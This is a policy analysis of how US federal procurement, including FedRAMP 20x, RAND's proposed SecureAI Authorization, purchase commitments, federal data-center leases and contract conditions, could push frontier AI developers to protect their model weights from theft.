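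Mitch and colleagues found that detailed rules are easier to understand and enforce, but can encourage companies to meet the listed requirements without thinking about security. Rules that set a goal leave room for better solutions, but they require a skilled security team at the company and a skilled outside reviewer. Small medical practices struggled with such rules under HIPAA because they had no in-house experts. Frontier developers have such experts, so a goal such as "no single employee can copy the weights" may suit them better than a list of approved products.

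A few precise rules would still be useful alongside such goals. The Orange Book's vendors could not predict how evaluators would interpret "named objects", a term that determined which parts of a system needed access controls. An AI developer would have the same trouble with a phrase like "adequate protection of weights". Defining the phrase early, with examples, would let the developer build the right defenses before the inspection.

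Timing is a greater problem for frontier models than it was for operating systems. A model may have a successor within months, so an evaluation lasting a year or more would certify something the developer had already replaced. The government could avoid this by assessing the networks and procedures that the developer uses for all its models, then checking only what changes. In 1991 the National Research Council proposed a similar method, with an independent review of the design before release, followed by evaluation in the field and systematic tracking of incidents. This would have let early customers use a product before the evaluation was complete. That may be acceptable for an office program whose flaws the vendor can repair, but a developer cannot recall stolen weights, so it would have to protect them before training produced anything worth stealing.

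Any standard would also need regular revision, because a fixed one loses value as attackers improve. Government offices do not always manage this well; the federal program for high-risk chemical plants went more than a decade without reviewing or updating its cybersecurity guidance. But suppliers are reluctant to invest in meeting a standard that keeps rising, so AI developers would need to know in advance when the requirements could change and how much notice they would get.

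The government has less bargaining power over frontier AI developers than it had over defense contractors. Many of those contractors have no other customer of comparable size, and the Pentagon can usually replace one small supplier with another, yet it still struggled to make them comply. Frontier developers earn most of their money elsewhere and are harder to replace. The computer industry of the 1980s is the closer comparison because its vendors also had a large commercial market. They accepted the government's modest requirements but abandoned most of the demanding ones. By that precedent, ordinary federal purchasing could probably get developers to adopt measures near SL2 or SL3, most of which they already have, but would be much less likely to pay for SL4.

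Commercial customers had no use for the Orange Book's classification labels, which made systems awkward to work with. The government has one advantage this time, because better protection of model weights need not change the product. A developer could provide it without driving customers away, as long as it did not slow the release of new models.

The benefit to other customers would again depend on whether agencies used a separate system. Securing a service built only for agencies would do little for other customers, but a requirement to secure the network where a developer trains its models would protect every product built from those models.

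Success would be harder to measure among AI developers than in Britain, where insurers can compare thousands of companies. There are only a handful of developers and no publicly confirmed thefts of model weights among them, too little data for a meaningful breach rate. Even a few years without a reported breach would be weak evidence of success. Assessors would have to learn more from each company by staging break-ins, recording how far they get, and investigating the near misses that developers now have little reason to report.

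## Making government purchasing faster, and what that does to security

A developer gains little from federal business that it must wait years to win, so a slow security review weakens the government's influence as a buyer. Agencies use most AI models as cloud services, which makes FedRAMP's review the most important one. Since 2025, FedRAMP has cut its paperwork and waiting times and given AI products priority. The White House has also dropped a security form that software sellers had to sign.

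### The traditional FedRAMP process

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) described the process in *Cloud Security* (2024). A company that wants to sell a cloud service to agencies usually goes through six steps:

1. The company finds a federal agency that wants the service and will sponsor it.
2. It writes a system security plan, which describes the controls it has or intends to add.
3. A third-party assessor, which the company hires, tests the service and reports the results.
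4. The company draws up a plan for fixing the weaknesses that the assessor found.
5. The sponsoring agency reviews the documents, settles its questions with the company and authorizes the service for its own use.
6. FedRAMP's office reviews the assessor's work and, once the company has fixed any remaining problems, lists the service as authorized.

Other agencies can then reuse the documents instead of ordering new tests, though each still makes its own decision to authorize the service. The requirements come in three levels (low, moderate and high), depending on how badly a failure would hurt an agency's work, its assets or individuals. The harm a thief could do with a model's weights does not raise the level.

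FedRAMP (2025) estimated that a new service would need two to three years to complete the process, if its maker could find a sponsor. The final review alone often took more than a year. In 13 years, just over 350 services had finished.

Reliable cost figures do not exist, because few companies or agencies tracked their costs. Eight providers gave GAO estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One counted only the assessor's fee, about $367,000, while a small business that also counted staff, contractors and changes to its systems reported $3 million. Agencies estimated that each sponsorship cost them between $12,000 and $706,000. The sponsoring agency pays this for a review that every other agency can use, which helps explain why sponsors were scarce. Some agencies never sponsored anything.

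Most of a provider's certification cost is the same however much it sells. If certification costs $3 million, a small company that expects $500,000 a year in profit from agencies needs six years to recover it, while a large company that expects $30 million a year needs about five weeks. Small companies therefore stay out of the government market, and agencies have fewer sellers to choose from.

For a frontier developer, the delay matters more than the fee. If the developer expects $20 million a year in profit from agencies, a two-year wait would cost it $40 million, more than ten times the highest cost estimate GAO received. A faster review can therefore make selling to the government more profitable even if the assessor charges the same.

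Long waits may also push agencies toward services that FedRAMP has not checked, though GAO's findings are weak evidence of this. Nine agencies, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told the budget office that they were using such services in early fiscal year 2023. When GAO asked two other agencies why they did this, officials mentioned specialized needs and services that were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO also blamed the budget office for failing to monitor compliance.

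### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP first dealt with its backlog. In Federal News Network's *FedRAMP putting final pieces in place for major modernization effort* (2026), director Pete Waterman says fewer than 20 of its more than 80 staff were working on assessments at the end of 2024. He moved almost everyone to that work, and by the autumn of 2025 the average review time had fallen from a year to under 30 days. FedRAMP did this with its smallest staff and budget in more than ten years.

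Better staffing was only part of the explanation. FedRAMP acknowledged that its board also let reviewers focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, rather than try to eliminate all risk as they had before. The 30 days cover only the sixth step, so they are not comparable with the two to three years for the whole process.

FedRAMP 20x, announced in March 2025, replaces the process itself. A provider can apply directly to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor, and it shows its security through measurable outcomes called "key security indicators". If an indicator concerns multifactor authentication, for example, the provider can supply data from its login system showing how many accounts use it, instead of describing its login rules in a security plan as it would have under the old process.

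| | Traditional process | FedRAMP 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | An agency must sponsor the service | The provider applies directly |
| Main evidence | Written descriptions, sometimes thousands of pages long | Measured indicators, with automated checks where possible |
| Choice of methods | FedRAMP prescribes detailed controls | The provider largely chooses its methods and justifies them |
| Outside assessor | Yes | Yes |
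| After approval | Mainly yearly assessments and a list of weaknesses to fix | Security data that agencies can consult at any time |

The Consolidated Rules for 2026, published in June, opened 20x to all providers and extended parts of it to services that FedRAMP had already authorized. The rules eliminate system security plans and the separate plans for fixing weaknesses, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change*. FedRAMP will accept no new applications under the traditional process after June 11, 2027, and plans to end existing traditional authorizations by the end of 2028.

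Some duties grew under 20x. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) lists quarterly reports, formal notice of significant changes, and a deadline as short as 15 minutes for reporting some security incidents. EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that an independent assessor must examine every indicator each year from January 2027. So 20x mainly reduces the requirements for description and advance approval.

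FedRAMP now calls its approvals "certifications" and sorts them into four classes. Class A is a new entry level, while B, C and D roughly match the old low, moderate and high levels. FedRAMP has not yet opened 20x certification for Class D.

Nobody has published an average time for 20x. FedRAMP opened applications for Class A on August 3, 2026, and granted the first certification on August 25. The first full Class C certification came in late October, about eight weeks after applications opened, but the product that earned it already held a pilot certificate. These times leave out the months a provider may spend preparing. FedRAMP aims to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete package.

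Faster certification doesn't guarantee that agencies will adopt a product faster. FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) reported in May that most agencies had not yet reviewed a 20x package, and many were unsure what to do with one.

### The priority lane for AI services

In August 2025 FedRAMP began giving priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify under the published criteria (FedRAMP, 2025), a service had to be in GSA's catalog, offer business features such as single sign-on, and keep customers' data separate. At least five large agencies had to want it, unless the government's council of chief information officers recommended it. The developer also had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

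The first product on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise, which joined on September 2 and was due to finish at the low level by early November. A government shutdown lasted until November 12. At the end of December, GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) still gave January as the expected date for the first three certifications from the AI lane. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had reached the moderate level, nearly eight months after joining the list. This was much slower than the target but far quicker than the two to three years FedRAMP had estimated for a new service.

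FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that by November 2026, Perplexity's AI search service held the first full Class C certificate. ChatGPT held a pilot certificate in Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government held one in Class B. Anthropic was among the companies still going through the certification process.

MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that the final rules for full certificates require more assurance than the pilot did. FedRAMP also gave the first pilot companies more help than it could give thousands of applicants. According to FedTech, each of the first three companies in the moderate pilot got five to six hours with the program's leaders before submitting. The pilot therefore shows that capable, well-supported companies can pass quickly, but it is much weaker evidence of how the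 process treats a careless company.

Developers wanted priority in FedRAMP's review. FedRAMP could have offered earlier reviews to those that guarded their model weights better, but it did not. None of its published criteria concerned theft from a developer's research network. Its newer scope rules also limit the review to systems that can directly affect customers' information, so most training systems still fall outside it.

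The reform could still help other customers. FedRAMP found that nearly every service it authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was a separate government product, often more expensive and less effective than the commercial one. It wants agencies to use ordinary commercial services instead. Any protection a developer adds for the government would then reach all of its customers, as the C2 features did.

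### The software attestation and the acquisition overhaul

FedRAMP examines cloud services in operation, while a 2022 federal memorandum, M-22-18, concerned how companies develop their software. It required agencies to get a signed statement that a company followed secure development practices before using its software. The common form for this statement, introduced in 2024, covered practices such as separating and monitoring the systems where the company built its product. This was one of the few federal requirements that covered a supplier's development environment, although it was not written with model weights in mind.

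The budget office rescinded the policy on January 23, 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, or ask for a list of a product's software components, but they no longer have to.

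"Unproven" is a fair description, given the poor record of self-attestation among defense contractors. But a signed statement let the government sue if it proved false, and the budget office put no common requirement in its place, so each agency now decides what to ask. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts that this will create more uncertainty for sellers. A company that once signed one form could have to answer a different questionnaire for each agency, which would mean more paperwork and perhaps less assurance.

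The Trump administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). In April 2025 the president ordered a rewrite of the whole regulation to keep only the provisions that are required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The new Part 40 gathers security rules that were scattered through the old text. It keeps the bans on certain foreign suppliers, such as Huawei and Kaspersky, and a short list of basic safeguards for contractors' systems.

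Putting the rules in one place saves sellers time without weakening any of the rules. But the Pentagon also used its own version of Part 40 to suspend outside CMMC assessments, which simplified purchasing by removing a test.

### When a certificate stops separating strong sellers from weak ones

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why a credential can inform a buyer who cannot observe quality directly. The credential works if a weak candidate would have to spend more money or effort to get it than it is worth, while a strong candidate can get it with little of either.

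Suppose that a government contract would bring either of two firms $5 million in profit before the cost of a required security certificate. The secure firm pays an assessor $2 million to confirm its existing security practices. The insecure firm must pay for the same assessment and spend another $10 million repairing its systems, for a total of $12 million. The government then simplifies the test. The insecure firm can now pass for $3 million by spending $1 million on consultants who know which figures the reviewers check, instead of repairing its systems.

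| | Secure firm | Insecure firm |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before the certificate | $5m | $5m |
| Cost of the certificate under the strict test | $2m | $12m |
| Gain from applying under the strict test | $3m | −$7m |
| Cost of the certificate under the easy test | $2m | $3m |
| Gain from applying under the easy test | $3m | $2m |

Only the secure firm applies under the strict test, so an agency can trust the certificate. If the test is easy, both firms apply and the certificate no longer helps the agency choose. The insecure firm may even win on price, because it hasn't paid for security.

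The easy test also removes the insecure firm's reason to improve. Suppose the certificate lets the firm win three such contracts, worth $15 million in total. Under the strict test, the firm would gain $3 million after paying the full $12 million, and its systems would be secure. Under the easy test, it would gain $12 million without repairing anything. More federal business can pay for better security, but only if companies need better security to win that business.

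Cutting the cost of certification can increase the reward for good security without changing the test. If the government removes useless paperwork that costs each firm $1 million, the secure firm's gain rises to $4 million and the insecure firm still loses $6 million.

Penalties can partly substitute for a harder test. Suppose the easy test stays, but an insecure firm faces a 20% chance of paying $15 million for a false statement. The expected penalty of $3 million raises its total cost to $6 million, so it loses money by applying. This works only if someone is likely enough to discover the lie.

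When a certificate is required also affects whether a firm will pay for one. Edwards (2026) reports in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the Department of Veterans Affairs told vendors in July that they could win a contract without already holding a certificate. A secure firm with a one-in-four chance of winning the $5 million contract would expect only $1.25 million from it, so it would spend $2 million on a certificate only after winning. The risk is that an agency that has already chosen a supplier and planned its work around the service will find it hard to refuse authorization.

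Nobody knows how hard it is for a provider with weak security to pass 20x. By September 2025, FedRAMP had received 27 submissions under 20x and granted 13 certifications. Some of the others may still have been under review, so these figures do not give a failure rate. A more informative test would have skilled testers attack a sample of services certified under each process and compare how far they got.

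### Which friction produces security

The example suggests judging a requirement by whether a well-protected company would find it much easier to meet than a badly protected one would. An attempted break-in by outside testers clearly meets this standard. A thousand-page description mostly does not, because a careless company can hire good writers to produce it. A second agency's review of documents that a first agency has already examined also mostly fails to meet it.

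Some paperwork makes systems less safe, which is an argument for fewer rules. FedRAMP long required providers to get approval before they made significant changes. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that approval took 4 to 12 months. In the meantime, a provider with a better way to isolate customers' data could not use it. Providers can now notify their customers instead of waiting for approval. They also used to pay engineers to maintain separate government versions and write special reports, and some of that money could have gone to defending the main product.

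This is a strong case against slow approvals and duplicate documents, but a weaker one against outside checks, and some rules impose both paperwork and checks. Several providers told GAO that they had to update their systems to meet federal requirements. Some may have been making the improvements the government wanted, while others may have been paying to maintain an inferior government version. Reformers who count all of these updates as compliance costs will cut too many requirements.

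People who favor moving more carefully can point to the incentives and staffing behind 20x. The provider chooses its methods, supplies most of the data and hires the assessor. Companies had already complained to GAO that assessors were inconsistent. FedRAMP has few reviewers, and its director wants the program to handle many thousands of services. A provider could also improve the numbers it reports without improving its security, for example by leaving badly protected machines out of the count. An independent assessor can catch this, but only with enough time and access to look beyond the provider's data.

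The objection is reasonable, but the old process had some of the same faults. Its assessors also worked for the providers, and a written plan is even easier to make look good than data from a live system. Dropping the sponsor and the long descriptions probably weakened security only a little. Reducing the assessor's role would be much riskier, because it would mainly make passing easier for providers with something to hide. Simplification can also remove substantive requirements along with paperwork, as happened when GSA narrowed its AI clause.

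### Sharing authorizations, reusing audits and monitoring continuously

The government can cut costs without weakening a test by running it once and sharing the result. In April 2023, FedRAMP had approved only 300 services, but the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations, an average of about five agency users per service. In fiscal year 2025, agencies reused existing authorization packages 350 times.

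The health department put its average cost of sponsoring a service at $69,000, and the Department of Veterans Affairs put its own at $380,000. If each of the 350 reuses avoided a cost in that range, agencies saved roughly $24 million to $133 million in a year. The true figure is probably lower, since an agency that reuses a package still has to read it.

Sharing also makes each certificate more valuable to the seller. In the earlier example, three contracts were enough to persuade the insecure firm to repair its systems, as long as the test was strict. But with an easy test, one mistake by an assessor can affect dozens of agencies at once, so agencies should spend part of what they save on a more thorough first assessment.

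Congress told agencies in 2022 to lean toward accepting existing authorizations, but they may still ask for more. The federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, said in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) that agencies "need to trust one another". Outsiders can no longer easily check whether they do, because FedRAMP's website stopped showing figures on reuse in July 2026, according to its change log. In November the program said it lacked the data to show how widely agencies were using products with pilot certificates.

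Class A applies the same idea to audits that companies already buy for commercial customers. In January 2026 FedRAMP (2026) proposed using outside assessments so that agencies could quickly try services for low-risk work. The first it accepted was SOC 2 Type II, in which an auditor checks over a period of months whether a company follows its own stated controls. A company that already has this report pays little extra for the certificate.

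SOC 2 is a reasonable filter for a small trial. It is much less suitable for judging whether a developer can stop an intelligence service, because the company picks the auditor and has considerable freedom in defining the controls. Only seven Class A certificates existed by November 2026, too few and too recent to tell whether the companies holding them suffer fewer breaches than others.

Continuous monitoring can also catch problems that arise between the yearly assessments of the traditional process. If an engineer accidentally exposes a database the day after an assessment, the assessor may not notice for 12 months, while an automated check could raise an alarm within hours. Monitoring works less well against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like an employee, and it can't cover systems that the provider has not connected to it.

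Every quarter, FedRAMP tests whether the provider of each certified service answers an urgent message sent to its security address. FedRAMP reported that providers of 652 services responded in July 2026 and providers of ten did not. It started the process of revoking those ten certificates. The test takes an attentive company very little effort and exposes neglected mailboxes, so it is an easy way to separate strong sellers from weak ones. But answering email is a low standard, and no comparable results exist for harder tests.

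Agencies also have to act on monitoring results. In June 2026 GAO made 12 recommendations on cloud security. It told the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). If agencies do not read the data, a provider can let its defenses slip after certification without losing any business.

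## Proposals to reward securing the developer's own systems

FedRAMP's reforms let developers win federal business faster but left most of their training systems outside the assessor's tests. Several proposals would cover those systems, either through new contract terms or other rewards such as land, electricity and shared research. The most detailed is SecureAI Authorization, which Mitch and colleagues developed at RAND in 2025.

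### How SecureAI would work

Under SecureAI, agencies could buy AI only from developers that had secured their models while building them. The Office of Management and Budget would first issue a memo extending M-22-18, its 2022 policy on secure software development, to frontier developers, particularly those whose models agencies reach through an authorized cloud provider. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council would then write a clause requiring authorization for every AI system the government buys. A new AI office within FedRAMP would set the requirements, accredit outside assessors and decide on applications for authorization.

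The office would place each model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Harm if somebody altered or compromised the model during development | Examples of government data | Security required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Moderate | Personnel and financial records | Equivalent of SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Serious | Law enforcement and infrastructure security data | Equivalent of SL4 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Secret and Top Secret material | Equivalent of SL5 |

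The tiers concern harm to the model during development, so an assessor would have to examine the network where the developer trains it. FedRAMP's ordinary review does not cover that network.

Suppose a developer sells a language model to businesses, and a federal personnel office wants to use it to sort job applications. The developer would go through five steps:

1. FedRAMP's AI office looks at how agencies will use the model and how sensitive the data is. It puts the model in the low tier.
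2. The developer hires an accredited assessor with expertise in AI security, which tests its defenses.
3. The developer submits a system security plan showing how it meets the requirements. (Mitch and colleagues also give a version in which the plan comes before the test, which seems more practical, since the assessor could then check the plan.)
4. The AI office grants an authorization to operate, and agencies can sign contracts for the model.
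5. For a fixed period, such as two years, the developer scans for weaknesses, reports incidents and undergoes periodic audits. It then applies for renewal.

A major model update also triggers a reassessment. A developer that released one every four months would face five reassessments before its first renewal, so the office would need a quick way to check only what had changed.

Suppose an audit in the tenth month finds that researchers can copy the weights to their laptops. The developer must write a corrective action plan that says who will fix the problem and by when. The AI office judges how serious the problem is, and can demand an immediate repair, require temporary protection or allow more time. If the developer fails to act, the office can suspend the authorization, which bars the developer from new federal work, or revoke it. The office can also warn other agencies that use the model.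 The design includes no fines, and the developer could still sell to non-federal customers.

### What happened to its legal basis

The budget office rescinded M-22-18 in January 2026, so the SecureAI memo would have nothing to supplement. The office could still issue a separate memo, because its power to set purchasing policy did not come from M-22-18. But that memo would require far more than the signed statement that the office had just dropped as burdensome.

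Other changes since 2025 would make SecureAI harder to implement. The administration is shortening the acquisition regulation, so a new clause for all AI purchases would need a strong justification. FedRAMP is phasing out the system security plan that the developer would write in SecureAI's third step. An updated SecureAI could use measured indicators instead, but someone would first have to devise them for a training network.

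The Pentagon has a firmer legal basis in Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act, which covers contractors' model weights and development methods. Under that section, it could adopt much of SecureAI without waiting for the budget office. Civilian agencies have no equivalent law.

### Problems with the three tiers

SecureAI's tiers depend on the government's data and how agencies use the model. The world's most capable model would be in the low tier if agencies used it only for job applications, even though its theft could do great harm. An older, weaker model would need SL5 if analysts used it to read Top Secret reports. Requiring SL5 there is reasonable as a defense against sabotage, because a corrupted model could mislead the analysts, but thieves would gain little from the older model's weights.

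Mitch and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. They write that such a program is meant to let the government use private AI safely, not to correct a market failure. A government that also wanted to prevent theft could rate each model twice, once for the data it handles and once for the damage it could do if stolen, and apply the higher rating. The National Security Agency's designation of covered frontier models could supply part of the second rating.

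The low tier also needs a clearer requirement. With a range from stopping amateurs (SL1) to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders (SL3), the personnel office's supplier would not know what it had to build.

SL5, which the top tier requires, may be out of reach. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, so enforcing the requirement strictly would keep every frontier model out of classified work. The Pentagon already has deals to put commercial AI on classified networks, so agencies would probably waive the rule, as they often did with the Orange Book. OpenAI and Anthropic would not qualify even for the moderate tier if, as reported, neither is above SL3. The government might do better to grant temporary authorizations with dated milestones, such as isolating the weight store within 18 months, and buy more as the developer meets them.

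A developer could also decide that the higher tiers are not worth the cost. To use invented numbers, if moderate-tier contracts added $30 million a year to its profit but reaching SL4 cost $200 million over a two-year authorization, moving up from the low tier would leave the developer $140 million worse off. It would stay in the low tier, or leave the federal market if even that became too expensive. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and point out that companies that do not depend on government work can already leave the program that covers contractors handling classified information.

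### SecureAI compared with a law, a certificate and voluntary cooperation

Mitch and colleagues compare SecureAI with three other approaches. The first is a new law under which a regulator would set security standards according to the computing used to train a model. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to plan a defense against hostile states and let government testers try to break in. The second is an industry certificate, for which a consortium of developers would write the standards, hire outside auditors and publish a list of certified models. The third is voluntary cooperation, in which companies would choose their own defenses and the government would help with standards, testing, staff vetting and intelligence.

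| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | High | High | Heavy |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgments, based on seven existing security programs, interviews and published literature. The law receives the highest security rating because it would bind every developer above the threshold, even though its standards would aim for roughly SL3 to SL4. SecureAI's top tier would require SL5, but only for developers that wanted classified work.

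The law and SecureAI also differ in their penalties. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping fines under the law at a share of annual revenue, perhaps 2%. For a company with $65 billion in revenue, roughly Anthropic's annualized figure in July 2026, the cap would be $1.3 billion. If federal contracts made up 1% of that revenue and earned a 30% margin, losing its SecureAI authorization would cost the company $195 million a year in profit. The regulator could also halt the training of new models, which would worry a developer racing its competitors more than either sum.

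SecureAI's main advantage over a law is speed, because it would use existing purchasing rules and not need an act of Congress. Its main disadvantage compared with an industry certificate is that officials know less than developers about which controls stop attacks at a reasonable cost. Companies may also take a standard they helped write more seriously than a government checklist. But a consortium that wants many members has reason to keep its standard easy, and it would lack the legal powers that Mitch and colleagues found backing industry-run programs elsewhere.

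The government could get some of the expertise it lacks from federally funded research centers. A proposal described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would have these centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess frontier models. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they would not depend on fees from the developers they assess. The proposal concerns what models can do, but the centers could also test a developer's network. The added review would take time and money.

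### Promises to buy secure services

A government can promise to buy something before it exists. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers could earn the money only by delivering vaccines that met a set standard. An agency could likewise promise to buy a stated amount of computing or AI services from any company whose model weight storage and training network passed an SL4 test by a certain date.

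The developer would then know, before paying for an isolated network, how much the agency would buy. In the earlier example, the developer needed $153 million in profit, or $510 million in extra sales. If it had only a 60% chance of passing the test, the promise would have to be worth $850 million in sales. If it also expected to split those sales evenly with two rivals, its expected profit would fall to $51 million, a third of what it needs. A separate promise to each company that passes would work better, but could cost the government three times as much.

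Taxpayers would pay nothing if every company failed, but if several passed, agencies might have to buy more AI than they could use. The promise could also cover only secure computing. A cloud provider could then build one well-protected data center and rent it to several developers, who would share a fixed cost that none wanted to bear alone.

The result would depend heavily on the test, so someone would first have to turn SL4 into conditions that a company can pass or fail. Federal agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not provided, so a promise of this size would need its own funding. The recent Pentagon and GSA deals commit the government to far less because they set ceilings but no minimum orders.

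### Land, power and permits

The government can also help developers get sites and electricity for their data centers. In a January 2025 executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), President Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that they could lease out for frontier AI data centers, aiming to have them running by the end of 2027. The companies would pay for the buildings and the power plants. The order's principles called for better cyber, physical and supply-chain security at the laboratories that develop, store and use powerful AI. Its definition of "lab-security measures" covered threats to a data center's operation, tampering with the information in it and unauthorized access to that information.

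The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought the order's security requirements were too weak to protect American AI from theft by foreign adversaries. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest cluster at the time. The government would help finance new power plants and speed up permits. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to security strong enough to resist China's best state-backed hackers. Datta's *Compute in America* lists the tools the government could use, including federal loans, shorter environmental reviews, and emergency powers to give data centers priority for gas turbines.

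The institute wants only secure companies to get electricity quickly, so that security no longer puts them at a disadvantage in the race between developers. According to the institute, a data center using Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build, or $11,250 a year over four years, while electricity cost only about 5% as much. Getting power on time therefore matters much more to a developer than getting it cheaply. If a cluster of 100,000 such chips stood idle for three months while waiting for a connection, the owner would waste about $281 million in capital costs, well above the $153 million that the developer in the worked example needed. A prudent owner would wait to buy the chips, but that would delay its next model.

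This approach would protect training clusters directly, regardless of what data government agencies handle. The developer would also have to agree to the security terms before building, when adding strong physical protection is cheapest. But researchers' laptops, code and offices would remain outside the zone unless the agreement covered them too. If a different company builds the data center, the developer that trains there would also need to sign.

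The government would have to keep some power over the developer once the cluster was running. A permit is hard to revoke once a power plant is built, but a lease or loan can carry conditions for as long as it lasts. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the government may keep ownership and inspection rights on federal land, and that projects there must often meet federal security rules during construction and operation. Inspectors with those rights could check whether a developer was keeping its promises without negotiating access to a private site.

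Developers could still build on private land or in Gulf states, which offer cheap energy and large investments. If the security terms were too expensive, a developer might train its models abroad, where American agencies would find it harder to protect them. The institute proposes making the American offer valuable enough to outweigh the cost.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025 and issued his own to speed up data center permits. A project can qualify on size alone. Agencies had ten days to begin looking for existing exemptions from lengthy environmental reviews, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer that can get a faster review without promising to protect its model weights has less reason to accept security terms in exchange for one later.

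Some federal land is now going to AI projects. The Energy Department selected the contractor Amentum for a proposed data center and power project at Savannah River, a 310-square-mile nuclear site in South Carolina. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the plan includes two gigawatts of on-site power, first from gas and later from nuclear reactors. A guarded federal site should make physical break-ins harder, but it would do little to stop an intruder who enters through the network or bribes an employee. Protection of any model trained there will therefore depend on the security terms that tenants must accept.

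### Public money for shared security research

A grant for security research can help every developer. If a public laboratory designs a cheap device that limits how fast data can leave a system that stores model weights, every developer can use it without repeating the work. A single developer would undervalue that research because it would count only its own savings.

Suppose that, in the worked example, research doubles the protection the developer gets from each dollar. Its best level of security spending falls from $174 million to about $133 million, and the chance of a breach falls from 4.5% to 3.2%. Other people's expected losses drop by about $262 million. The developer saves about $106 million in spending and expected losses combined, so it needs no further reward to adopt the result. Real research might achieve much less, and publishing a defense can help attackers study it.

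Taxpayers would pay for the research. Reviewers could judge the results without entering any developer's network, which makes grants easier to administer than SecureAI or a promise to buy. But the government would not learn which developers had installed the new defenses, and developers would still spend less than the public wants. In the example, the developer's chance of a breach remains above 2%, the level that was best for everybody before the research made protection cheaper.

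In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology released SP 800-239, a draft on the security of AI data centers. The law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) says the draft identifies threats and gaps in protection for systems that train and run models, and recommends basic defenses. The draft follows from the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. A finished version could provide part of the test that a purchase promise or a federal lease would need.

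The June 2026 executive order could also bring more money into the field. Mondaq reports that the budget office will review federal grant programs for ways to fund using AI to detect vulnerabilities. Finding flaws in widely used software would help developers and everyone else, but it is a different task from protecting model weights. RAND warned in 2024 that protecting weights adequately might require large investments starting immediately.

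### Making contracts depend on a review

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a simpler condition in a May 11 letter to President Trump. Large developers would have to complete a government evaluation of a new model and receive a "greenlight" for release before they could win federal contracts. The condition would apply to companies that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* notes that California uses a similar threshold in its safety reporting rules.

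The Commerce Department's AI testing center would provide the methods and much of the expertise. It would look for dangerous abilities, starting with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons. Taxpayers would presumably pay for most of the testing, which would also delay developers. The letter also recommends excluding officials from a review if their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Without such a rule, an agency in the Pentagon's position could have used the review against Anthropic during their dispute.

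A developer with a badly guarded network could still pass the evaluation, because it tests the model's abilities. The letter's recommendation closest to the developer's own security is that companies report serious incidents whether or not they have released the model involved. It cites unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos as a reason.

The government could extend the proposal by adding a test of the developer's network. A threshold based on the company suits such a test because one network may hold several models. It would also cover a large developer even when the agency's data was not sensitive, which would avoid the problem with SecureAI's tiers. The penalty for failing would be larger too, because the company would lose all new federal contracts instead of only the most sensitive ones. An agency that depended on the company's model would then have a strong reason to ask for an exception.

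The White House did not adopt the condition, and its June order kept early testing voluntary. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that participating developers will receive protection for their model weights and trade secrets, with details to be decided later. Those safeguards cover models in the government's testing program, so they do not necessarily change how a developer protects its other copies.

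Americans for Responsible Innovation had more success in Congress. It says it directly advocated for Section 1513, the enacted measure closest to a purchasing condition on the security of model weights.

The White House finished its testing framework on August 1 and previewed it to selected companies, according to The Next Web. More than 25 organizations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the administration to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on October 13 that the administration had still not done so.

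## When buying power is used for other ends

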